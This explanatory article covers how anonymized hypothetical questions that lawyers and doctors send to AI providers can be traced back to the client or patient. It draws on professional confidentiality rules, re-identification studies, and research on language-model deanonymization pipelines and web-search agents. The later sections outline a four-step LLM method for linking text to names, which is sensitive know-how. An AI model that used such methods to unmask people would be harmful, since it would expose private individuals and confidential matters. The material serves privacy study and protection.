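# Inferring confidential facts from anonymized queries sent to AI providers

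## Hypothetical questions and who can read them

Lawyers, doctors, bankers and researchers often need advice on matters they must keep confidential. One old way to get it is to ask a *hypothetical*, a question about a real matter rewritten without names so that it reads as an invented or general case. The professional changes "my client" to "a company" and puts the question to a colleague, an email list or, in recent years, an AI chatbot. The *asker* is the professional who sends the question, and the *subject* is the client, patient, company or matter behind it. The *provider* is the company that runs a hosted AI model and receives the questions sent to it. *Re-identification* is linking the nameless text back to its real subject.

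People leave names out of their questions partly because the answer rarely depends on them. They also expect that no reader will be able to tell whom the question concerns, and therefore believe they have disclosed nothing. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes many clinicians as assuming this when they omit names and record numbers from a prompt. Whether the assumption holds depends on who reads the text and what that reader already knows.

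No published study appears to have measured how often professionals' hypotheticals reveal who they are about, and even how often professionals ask them is hard to count. The nearest surveys suggest that many people will enter other details but not a name. In *ChatGPT Use Among Pediatric Health Care Providers*, 84% of respondents said they would be comfortable entering a diagnosis into a version of ChatGPT that complied with US health-privacy law, and 71% an age, but only 38% a name. Of the 204 students who used generative AI in *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements*, 74% said they had never entered a patient's name, ID or address, while 47% had entered real medical data, anonymized or not. Today's Family Lawyer reported in *Survey reveals widespread use of unauthorised and open source AI* that 59% of 200 UK legal professionals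 had used unapproved AI tools for client work. That figure comes from a software vendor, and it does not measure how many of them had disguised the client first.

In *Physician Use of Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 106,942 actual questions and answers from 989 physicians in China, which is better evidence than a survey. Their software flagged 2.68% of the questions as containing sensitive information, and they judged the privacy risk low. But the software searched for personally identifiable information, so it probably would not have flagged a well-written hypothetical. The 2.68% is therefore closer to the rate at which doctors left identifiers in than to the rate at which a question without identifiers could still point to a patient. Only about 12% of the questions concerned clinical practice.

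### An example

Take an invented question that a lawyer might type into a chatbot:

> A mid-sized listed medical-device maker sterilizes its products at an outside plant and replaced its finance chief this quarter. It has learned that the plant falsified records. Must it tell the market before it reports its results?

The question includes several *quasi-identifiers*, details that identify nobody alone but narrow the candidates when combined. These are the company's size, its stock-market listing, its industry, the outside sterilization plant, and the new finance chief. The question contains no *direct identifier*, a detail that identifies the subject by itself, such as a company name or an account number.

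These details rule out more companies for a reader with more *auxiliary information*, which is whatever the reader already knows or can look up, such as news, court dockets or client lists. Listed companies announce a change of finance chief, so anyone can search for that detail. Fewer people know who sterilizes a particular company's products. The companies that fit the details, given what a reader knows, form the *anonymity set*, and researchers write its size as *k*. If twenty device makers fit, k is 20 and a random guess among them has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. If only one fits, k is 1 and the query identifies the company just as typing its name would. For the same query, k can be 20 for a casual reader and 1 for an analyst who covers the industry.

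### What can leak

An anonymized query can reveal the subject's identity, the confidential fact, and the existence of the inquiry, but it does not always reveal all three.

A reader can most obviously infer the company's identity. The query includes the confidential fact, that the plant falsified records, and omits only the company's name. A reader who works out which device maker changed its finance chief and sends its products out for sterilization therefore learns the confidential fact too. Someone who already knows which company the lawyer represents can learn what went wrong there just by reading the query. Privacy researchers call the first case *identity disclosure*, finding out whom a record describes, and the second *attribute disclosure*, learning something sensitive about a person one has already identified.

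A question can reveal that an inquiry exists even when the asker has removed all the facts. Suppose the lawyer shortens the example to "When must a listed company disclose misconduct by a supplier?", leaving out the falsified records and the finance chief. An observer who knows that the lawyer works for only one device maker still has reason to think that the company has a supplier problem and is worried about its disclosure duties.

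A footnote in the American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024) gives the example of a lawyer who asks an email group for court decisions on whether police may search a garbage bin outside a home without a warrant. Readers could infer that the lawyer has a client whose bin the police searched, that the search turned up evidence, that the lawyer would like to suppress it, and that the lawyer does not know all the case law. If they can also tell who the client is, the general question has disclosed all of that. One of the sample medical questions that Qiu and colleagues printed is a request for help in telling sirenomelia, a rare birth defect in which the legs are fused, from incomplete caudal regression. The question may have come from a textbook, but if it was about a real patient, only a few people could have been that patient.

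### Who might be reading

A lawyer who phones a colleague has one listener. A typed question leaves a copy, and several sorts of observer may come to see the copy or its traces:

- The provider's staff and software. The lawyer Stephen Embry, writing in Above the Law in 2026, points out that most tools keep conversations for some time whatever the privacy settings (30 days in ChatGPT's case) for safety and other monitoring, and that users have no guarantee against human review.
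- Outsiders who obtain the logs, such as hackers, opposing litigants or prosecutors. A US judge has already held, in the Heppner case that Morvillo Abramowitz describe, that privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with an AI tool.
- Readers of published usage data. The physicians' questions that Qiu and colleagues analysed came from a company in Xiamen that ran a website giving access to OpenAI's models. The company had the physicians' consent and anonymized the records before the researchers worked on them, and a few of the questions are now in print.
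- Users of models trained on the logs, if a model reproduces or confirms something that an earlier user typed.

These observers hold very different auxiliary information. A provider has the asker's account details alongside the text. A litigant who obtains a log usually already knows which company it is pursuing and wants to learn the confidential fact. Someone who reads a published sample has little beyond the text. More than one company may also handle a query. The Chinese physicians, for example, typed their questions into one firm's website, which passed them to another firm's models.

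Weatherhead and colleagues count the provider as a potential adversary when no contract requires it to protect patient information. In this literature, "adversary" describes what a party could do with the text, not its intentions. Many people who ask such questions would not think of the provider as a reader. Embry, who admits to having felt the temptation, describes lawyers under deadline who believe they have disguised the client, or who start carefully and then add facts in follow-up prompts to get a better answer.

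### The professional test

Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a template on which US states base their own binding codes, forbids a lawyer to reveal information relating to a client's representation unless the client gives informed consent or an exception applies. The rule generally covers the client's identity and even facts already on the public record. Comment 4, an explanatory note to the rule, extends the ban to remarks that reveal nothing protected in themselves but could reasonably lead someone else to discover protected information. It allows hypotheticals so long as there is "no reasonable likelihood" that the listener can determine the identity of the client or the situation involved. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* contain the same sentence on hypotheticals.

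Because of the word "or," a hypothetical fails the test if a reader recognizes the situation, even if the reader never learns the client's name. The word "listener" ties the test to a particular audience, just as k depends on a particular observer. Our device maker's lawyer could safely put the example to a family-law practitioner in another country but not to a securities lawyer who follows the industry.

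The association's ethics committee first worked out the rule for a lawyer who consults a single lawyer at another firm, in Formal Opinion 98-411 (1998). The opinion lets the asker "suppose" a set of facts and frame an issue, in a passage that O'Roark's *Can We Talk?* reproduces for the clients of a Kentucky malpractice insurer. O'Roark stresses that the asker bears the risk, and breaks the rule if the colleague can recognize the client from the details. Moss and Bridge (1999), in *Can We Talk*, thought the opinion rested on little authority, but took it to require the client's explicit consent when the colleague could foreseeably link the facts to the client later, if those facts are not generally known and might prejudice or embarrass the client.

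The committee imagined a colleague whom the asker knows, and who checks for conflicts of interest and keeps the matter quiet even without a formal promise. The Colorado Bar Association's *Ethical Duties Pertaining to Lawyers Consulting Other Lawyers About a Client's Matter* (2019), however, notes that the colleague may owe the client no duty of confidentiality, and advises lawyers to share only what the consultation needs. Virginia's bar raised a different concern in its Opinion 1642, that a hypothetical "encounters difficulties as more details are revealed", as quoted by McGuireWoods.

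In 2024 the American Bar Association's committee did not give lawyers the same latitude on listservs, the email discussion groups where they trade questions. Under Formal Opinion 511, since revised as 511R, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent to post even an abstract question if it is reasonably likely to allow a reader "then or later to infer" the client's identity or the situation. The committee reasoned that the asker does not know who is on the list, cannot expect its members to keep a confidence, and may be writing to the opposing lawyer.

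The committee also said the risk is highest when the facts are unusual, the press is covering the matter, the legal community is small, or the lawyer has only one client, as in-house counsel do. The UNC School of Government's *Confidentiality Obligations for Local Government Lawyers Participating in Listservs* notes that many town and county attorneys post from an email address that names the government they work for, which reveals the client regardless of what they write. The committee accepted questions so general that even someone who knows whom the lawyer represents could not connect them to a client.

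"Or later" is the hard part for the device maker. Suppose nobody can link the question to the company on the day the lawyer sends it. Two months later, the company announces that its sterilization plant falsified records, and k drops to 1 for anyone who still has the text. The falsification is public by then, but if the copy is dated, the reader also learns that the company knew about it before reporting its results.

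The provider of a hosted model differs from both kinds of reader the committee considered: a trusted colleague who has checked for conflicts, and a group of possible opponents. The risk of sending it a hypothetical depends largely on its contract and on how long it keeps the text. The committee addressed generative AI separately in Opinion 512, later in 2024.

The association's opinions are advisory, and Minnesota has declined to follow 511R. The Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board's *Lawyer Confidentiality Obligations When Communicating on Listservs* (2025) relies on an exception in the state's Rule 1.6 that the Model Rules lack. A Minnesota lawyer may reveal information if privilege does not cover it, the client has not asked for secrecy, and the lawyer reasonably believes that disclosure would not embarrass the client or be likely to harm them. The board therefore found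 511R "overly restrictive" for Minnesota. It reasoned that lawyers disciplined elsewhere for online posts would have broken Minnesota's rule too, because what they posted was privileged, embarrassing or otherwise confidential.

When a disclosure would be harmless, the national committee still leaves the choice to the client, while Minnesota leaves it to the lawyer's reasonable judgment. Neither view makes re-identification less likely, and Minnesota's version of comment 4 has the same sentence on hypotheticals. Minnesota's exception would not help the device maker's lawyer either, because news of falsified sterilization records would plainly hurt the client.

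Doctors have an equivalent duty, and their regulators emphasize that small details can identify a patient when combined. The UK General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* defines personal information as information that identifies someone either by itself or in combination with other available information. The GMC's *Using social media as a medical professional* cautions that pieces of information that don't breach confidentiality on their own may together be enough for the patient, or someone close to them, to recognize the case. A relative knows the dates, the ward and the symptoms, which is more auxiliary information than most strangers could gather. *Using social media*, from the MDU, a body that defends British doctors, similarly warns that someone may piece together the details of a case that a doctor has discussed anonymously on a professional forum. The Medical Council of New Zealand's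 *Guidance on using artificial intelligence AI in patient care* (2026) requires that AI not share patient-identifiable information outside the care setting.

These tests assumed a reader with a human's patience and memory. *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (2025), from the Illinois ARDC, the state body that regulates lawyers, has a category of "De-Identified Information" that includes "true hypotheticals" that satisfy comment 4. But it cautions that AI systems are "exceptionally good at detecting patterns and correlations" that may re-identify information a human would take to be anonymous, so a question that passed the test in 1998 could fail it today. The guide extends the concern to hypotheticals on blogs and listservs, since developers train AI systems on text from the internet, and it calls de-identified information "not risk-free". For sensitive matters, it encourages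 lawyers to go beyond their own sense of what is anonymous and use more formal methods, and it refers them to the US government's guidance on de-identifying health records.

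## How a few details single out one client or matter

Each detail in a hypothetical rules out some of the candidates, and simple multiplication gives a rough idea of how many remain. If there are N candidates to begin with, and detail i fits a share p_i of them, then

k ≈ N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

This example uses the lawyer's question about the medical-device maker whose sterilization plant falsified its records. We assume that there are 4,000 publicly listed companies and that any of them could be the client. The proportions in this table are invented.

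| Detail in the question | Share of remaining companies that fit (invented) | Companies left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes medical devices | 3% | 120 | 5.1 |
| Mid-sized | one third | 40 | 1.6 |
| Sterilizes at an outside plant | one half | 20 | 1.0 |
| Changed finance chief this quarter | 5% | 1 | 4.3 |

Together, the four details leave one candidate, though none of them comes close to identifying the company by itself. If 5% of all listed companies changed finance chief this quarter, for example, that detail alone would leave 200 candidates.

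The last column gives the same arithmetic in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and a detail that fits a share p of them carries log₂(1/p) bits. Singling out one company among 4,000 takes log₂(4,000), or about 12 bits, and the four details add up to 12. The industry and the finance chief matter most, supplying more than nine of the 12 bits. Without the finance chief, the question would fit 20 companies, but without the sterilization plant it would fit only two. A reader who cannot find out who sterilizes for whom would also be left with two candidates.

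The number of candidates also matters. Singling out one person among the 248 million who lived in the United States in 1990 takes about 28 bits, so a listed company needs far less description than a patient does. A reader who knows who sent the query can start with far fewer than 4,000 candidates.

### When k is about 1

A k of 1 is an average here, and it does not guarantee that only one company fits. The client certainly fits, since the lawyer was describing it, but some other company may fit by chance. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give formulas for both of the things a reader would like to know. Let p be the chance that a random candidate fits every detail, and n the number of candidates. The chance that the true subject is the only match is

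ξ = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

and the chance that a reader who picks one of the matches at random picks the right one is

κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

For the device maker, n is 4,000 and p is 1 in 4,000, so ξ is about 37% and κ about 63%. The 12 bits that seemed exactly enough therefore give a reader somewhat better than even odds of identifying the company. One more detail that fits one company in 20, such as the state where it is headquartered, would raise ξ to 95% and κ to between 97% and 98%. As a rule of thumb, a reader needs four or five bits beyond log₂(N) to be confident.

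This estimate depends on the shares, which people tend to guess wrongly because details are often correlated. Each share should be calculated among the companies that match all the earlier details, as in the table. Suppose the lawyer knows only that half of all device makers use an outside plant, but 90% of the mid-sized ones do because few of them can justify a plant of their own. That detail then leaves 36 companies instead of the 20 the lawyer expected, and the final k is about 2. When one detail largely implies another, multiplying average shares counts the same information twice and so exaggerates the risk.

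Details that seldom go together cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous to the client because the question looks safer than it is. If only one mid-sized device maker in ten sent its products out, mentioning the plant would narrow the field to four companies, and the lawyer would think there were five times as many.

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) includes a sample table of twelve patients with no names. Half are white and five are women, so if race and sex were independent, two or three patients would be white women, but only one is. Real populations are similarly uneven. In the 1990 census, one Illinois ZIP code was mostly a retirement community with fewer than 12 residents under 65, and another had only two Black women.

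### What studies of whole populations found

Sweeney had already identified the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data without names. The data included each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and matched it to the hospital data, since it had the same details along with names.

Sweeney's 2000 paper used summary tables from the 1990 census to estimate how many other Americans could be matched the same way. She concluded that 87% of the population, 216 million of 248 million people, probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

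The widely cited 87% figure is probably too high. Sweeney split each ZIP code's residents into age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If the group had 4,380 people or fewer, Sweeney counted everyone in it as likely to be unique. But some people share a combination, while other combinations belong to no one. A group of exactly 4,380 averages one person per combination, as in the device maker example, and only about 37% of its members would have a combination that no one else shares.

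Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, assumed births were spread evenly over the year and calculated that 61% of people in 1990 and 63% in 2000 would have a unique combination of demographic details. Golle could not say for certain why Sweeney's figure was higher, but suspected that the coarse age bands in the 1990 ZIP-code data were partly responsible. Sweeney's counting rule would have raised the figure in any case.

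For someone who wants to disguise a case, Golle's more useful result is how much protection a vaguer birth date gives:

| Known along with sex | Unique, by ZIP code | Unique, by county |
|---|---|---|
| Full date of birth | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Among people under 50, the typical person shared sex, ZIP code and birth year with about 200 others. This figure is relevant because a doctor's question more often gives an age than a birth date. If the question also mentions a condition that affects one person in 200, only about one of those 200 people would be expected to have it. People who are not unique may still not be well hidden. With the county and the full birth date, 14.8% of people were unique, and about 29% more were in groups of two to five.

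Golle's count shows that adding up bits can overstate how many people are identifiable. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts ZIP code, sex and birth date together at 29.7 bits, assuming they are independent. Singling out one person in the 1990 population took only about 28 bits. More than a third of people were not identifiable, even though the total suggested that nearly everyone might be, because a total in bits is an average over crowded and sparsely populated places. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (2025), Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye added a second number that measures how unevenly people fall into groups. Their model predicted identification success rates much better than rules of thumb based on bits alone.

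They also showed how sharply success can fall as the pool of candidates grows. By their model, a method that identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a pool of 10,000. Across 476 such curves, forecasts for a pool ten times larger were off by about five percentage points. If an experiment picks the right subject from a short list, its results need to be corrected for pool size before a lawyer can infer much from them about 4,000 listed companies.

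#### Timelines

Professionals' questions often describe sequences of events rather than fixed facts like birth dates and ZIP codes, and the closest evidence on how identifying such sequences are comes from location data. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position to the nearest antenna and hour. Knowing four places and times for each person was enough to single out 95% of them. Making the records coarser did not help much. Uniqueness fell only as about the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would reduce it by about a fifth.

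The percentage depends on the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen, and that more points raised this only to about 80%.

A case history is structured somewhat like phone records. "Acquired a rival in the spring, restated its accounts in the summer, lost its finance chief in the autumn" gives three points on a timeline, and a company's announcements supply the dates. The comparison is loose, since phone records log every call to the hour and a lawyer can write "recently" instead of a date. Still, it suggests that deleting one of the events would protect the client more than replacing months with seasons.

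#### Incomplete data

An observer rarely has a list of everyone who might fit the details. Rocher and colleagues begin their 2019 paper with the example of an insurer that publishes 1,000 nameless records, 1% of its customers. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee it knows has breast cancer. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out.

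The researchers tested that defense with a statistical model that learns from a small sample how common each detail is and which details go together. The model then estimates how likely a given record is to be unique in the full population. When it was trained on 1% of the US data and rated a record more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 5% of the time. Withholding the other 99% therefore does little to protect an unusual record.

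"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" reports that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. Its abstract applies that figure to Americans. Most short questions contain far fewer than 15 attributes, but a pasted case summary could easily have that many.

### Rules for publishing data, applied to a question

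Most of the rules that statisticians and regulators use to decide when data is safe to release assume a table with many rows and known columns, so they may be a poor guide for a person about to type a hypothetical.

*K-anonymity* is the simplest of these rules. A table meets it if every row shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other rows. A publisher that held a table of all 4,000 listed companies and wanted k to be at least 5 could delete the column for finance chiefs, which would leave the device maker among 20 matching companies. The rule doesn't work for a single question because the question is the only row, and the asker has to estimate how many other companies match it. Free text also has no fixed columns, so somebody must decide that "replaced its finance chief" is a quasi-identifier and "must it tell the market" is not. Rocher and colleagues point out that even for tables,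 k-anonymity is hard to achieve when each row has many attributes, as a long narrative does.

*L-diversity* addresses sensitive facts that can leak even when nobody has been identified. If five patients share the same age and postcode and all five have HIV, the table is 5-anonymous, but anyone who knows that a neighbor is among them knows the diagnosis. L-diversity therefore requires each group to contain at least *l* different values of the sensitive fact. A single question contains only one version of the confidential fact, so *l* is always 1, and a reader's uncertainty about the subject is the only protection. That uncertainty doesn't help if the reader narrows the device maker to two companies and finds that both use the same sterilization plant. The plant's falsified records are a problem for both companies, so an investor could sell both stocks without knowing which one asked.

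Companies differ in size much more than people do, so agencies that publish business totals use other rules. A *dominance rule* blocks a total if one or two companies account for more than, say, 85% of it. The *p% rule* blocks it if one contributor could subtract its own figure and estimate another's to within p%. Suppose the lawyer adds that the plant's three device customers pay it $100 million a year between them, and the real payments are $70 million, $20 million and $10 million. The customer that pays $20 million can subtract its own bill and conclude that the largest pays no more than $80 million, which is within 15% of the truth. The total would fail the dominance rule, since two customers make up 90% of it, and the p% rule with p set at 15.

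The original question would pass both rules, but only because it contains no totals, so passing doesn't show that it is safe. The reasoning behind the rules is still useful. "A leading maker of insulin pumps" could describe only a few firms, however many small ones make pumps. And the person most likely to decode the question is someone with inside figures, such as another customer of the same plant.

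#### US health privacy law

*Informing the Public* (Barth-Jones, 2020), a set of slides by an epidemiologist, describes the two ways to de-identify health records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Under Safe Harbor, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, account numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is very small, taking into account other information the expected recipient could reasonably obtain.

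Golle's table shows why Safe Harbor is strict about dates and places, but the rule leaves most of the story in a hypothetical intact. HIPAA does not protect a device maker. If it did, the only obvious problem in the lawyer's question would be "this quarter". Changing that to "this year" would leave about four matching companies, if 5% change finance chief each quarter, and the industry, the size and the outside plant could all stay. A patient's question would likewise keep the diagnosis, the job and the order of events. Safe Harbor also covers any other unique identifying characteristic, but the doctor would have to estimate k again to know what is unique.

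*Risks to Patient Privacy* reports that most US states follow a version of Safe Harbor when they release hospital data, yet it re-identified patients in the data from Maine and Vermont.

Expert Determination is the better test because it takes account of who receives the information and what else they can look up. But it is slow and expensive. A hospital could hire an expert to approve a standard way of preparing thousands of questions, but no doctor will hire one for a single question.

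#### The motivated intruder and the recipient

The UK's Information Commissioner recommends imagining a *motivated intruder*, a reasonably competent person who starts without inside knowledge and wants to identify the subject. The intruder uses the internet, public records and ordinary inquiries, but does not break the law. This test works on free text, unlike the rules for tables. An intruder with the lawyer's question would list the mid-sized device makers, check which of them announced a new finance chief, and narrow the list to about two. The intruder might then look for a supplier's customer list or call a former employee, so the question would probably fail the test.

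The test's flaw is that it assumes the attacker is a stranger with a search engine, when a patient's sister or the device maker's competitor may have inside knowledge. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) argues in *Between nuance and caution* for considering every relevant attacker, including people the holder never expected to receive the data.

EU law has also had to settle whether the same text can be anonymous for one reader and not for another. The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025) arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with a random 33-character code in place of each name. Only the Board could link the codes to people. The EU's data protection supervisor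 decided that Deloitte had received personal data and that the Board should have told people it would share their comments.

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. They may be anonymous to a recipient that cannot undo the coding and has no other reasonable way to identify anyone, such as cross-checking against other information. But the Board could identify the authors, so it had a duty to inform them whether or not Deloitte could identify them too. The CJEU sent the case back to the lower court.

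Data protection law covers people, so the device maker is outside the ruling, but its new finance chief is a person anyone can look up. The ruling matters more for a doctor's question about a patient. The doctor knows who the patient is, so the doctor's own duties do not depend on whether the provider could find out. For the provider, the issue is whether it could reasonably identify the patient by combining the text with its other data. It has the asker's account details and a search engine. Stalla-Bourdillon reads the judgment as making whoever claims that data are anonymous responsible for ruling out identification.

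The court declined to decide whether Deloitte was a *processor*, a firm that handles data only on a client's instructions. Many AI providers are processors under their business contracts. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's guidance does not allow a client to judge anonymity from its processor's point of view, so a hospital there could not treat its queries as anonymous just because its provider can't identify the patients. Stalla-Bourdillon also criticizes the court for considering only the expected recipient, which leaves out a hacker who steals the provider's logs.

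### Unique does not mean identified

Many specialists think that uniqueness studies make re-identification look easier than it is. A description that fits only one person is harmless until somebody links it to a name, which requires a second source that contains both the name and the same details.

Barth-Jones made this case about Weld in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). IAPP's *Research paper reexamines reidentification* (2012) describes the main argument as concerning "the myth of the perfect population register". To be sure she had the right man, Sweeney needed a list of everyone in Cambridge, but the voter list had 54,805 names and included only registered voters. It would not have shown an unregistered resident with Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code.

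*The Illusory Privacy Problem* (2011), which Barth-Jones wrote with Jane Yakowitz, makes the general point that only people who are unique in both the released sample and the wider population are open to attack. Some people who are unique in the sample have a double in the population, and some who are unique in the population are not in the sample.

Rocher and colleagues later calculated that, on the three details Sweeney used, Weld had a 58% chance of being unique and the match had a 77% chance of being correct. Barth-Jones was right that the match was uncertain. But Weld had five children, and if the hospital data had included that number, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. The objection weakens quickly once a reader has slightly more than the minimum information needed to single someone out.

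Sweeney's team later ran a fairer test on volunteers for a genome project (Schneier 2013, *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*). About 579 of the 1,130 volunteers had given a birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the team matched 241 of them to names using voter rolls and other public records. The project checked the names and found that 97% were correct if nicknames counted. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, on Sweeney's own site, puts the share of correct names at 84–97%.

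*Precision* is the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of the targets that the attacker correctly identifies. Here precision was very high and recall was about 40%, a large share to identify from three details. That is well below Golle's 63% for the whole country, as Barth-Jones would expect, since some people were missing from the records.

The most reassuring evidence comes from counts of real attacks, such as *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* summarizes what appears to be the same review, which found only six attacks on health data. Researchers carried out most of them as demonstrations, and only one targeted data that met a recognized standard such as HIPAA's. That attack re-identified 0.013%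 of records.

There are reasons to discount this. Six is a small number, and someone who identifies a patient for gain has no reason to publish. In a 2015 correction, El Emam and colleagues disclosed that they all did paid consulting on de-identification and that El Emam had founded a company in the field, though this does not make the count wrong. The bigger problem for hypotheticals is that none of the six attacks involved clinical text, and a question typed between appointments has not been de-identified under Safe Harbor or any other standard.

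El Emam also argued that uniqueness would decline in very large datasets, and estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a location dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the method behind that estimate on phone records for a million people. From a sample of 200,000 and two known points, the method predicted that 30% of the million would be unique, but about 70% were. They showed that the method always gives the lowest possible answer because it assumes that everyone who is not unique has exactly one double.

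Using their own model, they estimated that four data points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. They could prove only that the share was at least 22%, so the 93% depends on the model being right. De Montjoye, an author of most of the high estimates, also has a stake in this argument.

The missing register is a real obstacle to identifying a patient, but hardly one to identifying a listed company, because stock exchanges publish complete lists of the companies that trade on them. Of the four details, only the sterilization plant is hard to look up, and a reader who cannot check it still has only two candidates. A reader can also do harm without being certain. An investor can trade on a one-in-two chance, and a wrong guess can damage a company that had nothing to do with the question. A question can also fail comment 4's "no reasonable likelihood" test well before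 anyone has proof.

In practice, many hypotheticals stayed anonymous because checking them took a lot of work. To find the device maker, someone had to list 40 companies and look up the finance chief and sterilization arrangements of each, and few readers would bother for one stranger's question. With language models, that search takes much less work.

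## How language models work out whom a text describes

Researchers automated searches of this kind long before chatbots existed, but their methods needed data that somebody had already arranged in a table.

In the 2000s, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov developed a well-known method for identifying people in anonymized data. Netflix had published its customers' movie ratings without names, and they linked some of the records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method scored each record by its similarity to what the attacker already knew about a person. Sharing an obscure film counted for more than sharing a hit, just as knowing that a company has a new finance chief narrows the field more than knowing that it is mid-sized. The method allowed for small errors in ratings and dates, and it gave an answer only if the best record scored well ahead of the next.

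Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the attack in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, replacing the hand-built scoring with two language models. They drew 1,000 Netflix customers at random and gave the attacker a few of one customer's ratings, with errors added to the stars and dates. The models had only plain-language instructions to compare films, ratings and dates, but they could write and run code. The old method and both models found nearly every customer from eight ratings. With only two ratings, the old method found 56.0% of customers and GPT-5 found 79.2%.

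The gain did not extend to every model. Claude 4.5 scored only 53.3% with two ratings, and its results varied widely between runs. The old method reached 60.2% when it allowed larger errors in the dates. Movie ratings are also very different from a lawyer's question, because every record had the same columns and the right customer was always among the candidates. The more relevant finding is that nobody had to design a method for comparing the records.

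### From a text to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, extended the approach to ordinary writing. Their system has four steps, which would apply to the lawyer's question roughly like this:

1. A model extracts the clues. From the question it would list a mid-sized, listed device maker, an outside sterilization plant and a new finance chief.
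2. Software searches for candidates. It turns the clues and every candidate's profile into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that put texts with similar meanings close together, and keeps the nearest profiles.
3. A model reasons over this shortlist and picks the best match or none. A stronger model may then check the pick.
4. The system calibrates its confidence. It scores each pick and discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer names, but more of them are right.

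Older methods lacked the extraction step, which can pick up facts that the writer never stated. Lermen and colleagues cite Robin Staab and colleagues, who showed that models can infer a person's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy, and Yuntao Du and colleagues, whose system got such attributes right 85% to 92% of the time. A doctor who mentions a patient seen "in A&E", for example, has probably revealed that the hospital is in Britain or Ireland. Anyone estimating k for a question should count implied details as well as stated ones.

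To test the four steps, Lermen and colleagues found 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed names and links from these people's Hacker News accounts and mixed the accounts into a pool of about 89,000. Given a LinkedIn profile, the system had to find the same person's account.

| Method | People found at 90% precision | People found at 99% precision |
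|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning over the shortlist | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the old method found one person and the full system found about 445. Search alone often ranked the right account near the top but not first, so most of the improvement came from having a model read the shortlist.

This task resembles that of a litigant who already knows which company it is pursuing and is searching a log of anonymous questions. The texts differ more than the tasks do, because a Hacker News account can hold years of comments on many subjects, while the lawyer's question has 37 words.

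With that much text, the system's success rate fell slowly as the pool grew. At 90% precision, it found 68.3% of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55.2% in the full pool of 89,000. Extrapolating to a million candidates gives about 45%. The scaling model from Rocher and colleagues allows for much steeper declines. The slow decline probably means that some accounts contained enough detail to stand out in a pool of any size, while others would have been hard to find even in a small one.

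Lermen and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could go from anonymized text to a name. They took 338 Hacker News users whose identities they could check, had a model summarize each user's posts, and removed the direct identifiers. They then gave each summary to an agent that could search the web but had no list of candidates. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), got 25 wrong, and declined to answer for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers did not publish the agent or its prompts, to prevent misuse.

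Hypotheticals used to be protected because checking them was tedious, but the low price of using a model weakens that protection. Lermen and colleagues say that their models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but an investigator might need hours for each person. Someone who obtained 1,000 stored questions could try all of them with a model for between $1,000 and $4,000.

The 67% figure does not carry over to hypotheticals, because the users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names and so had little reason to be careful about what else they posted. The researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes on other accounts.

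### Short texts and rare matches

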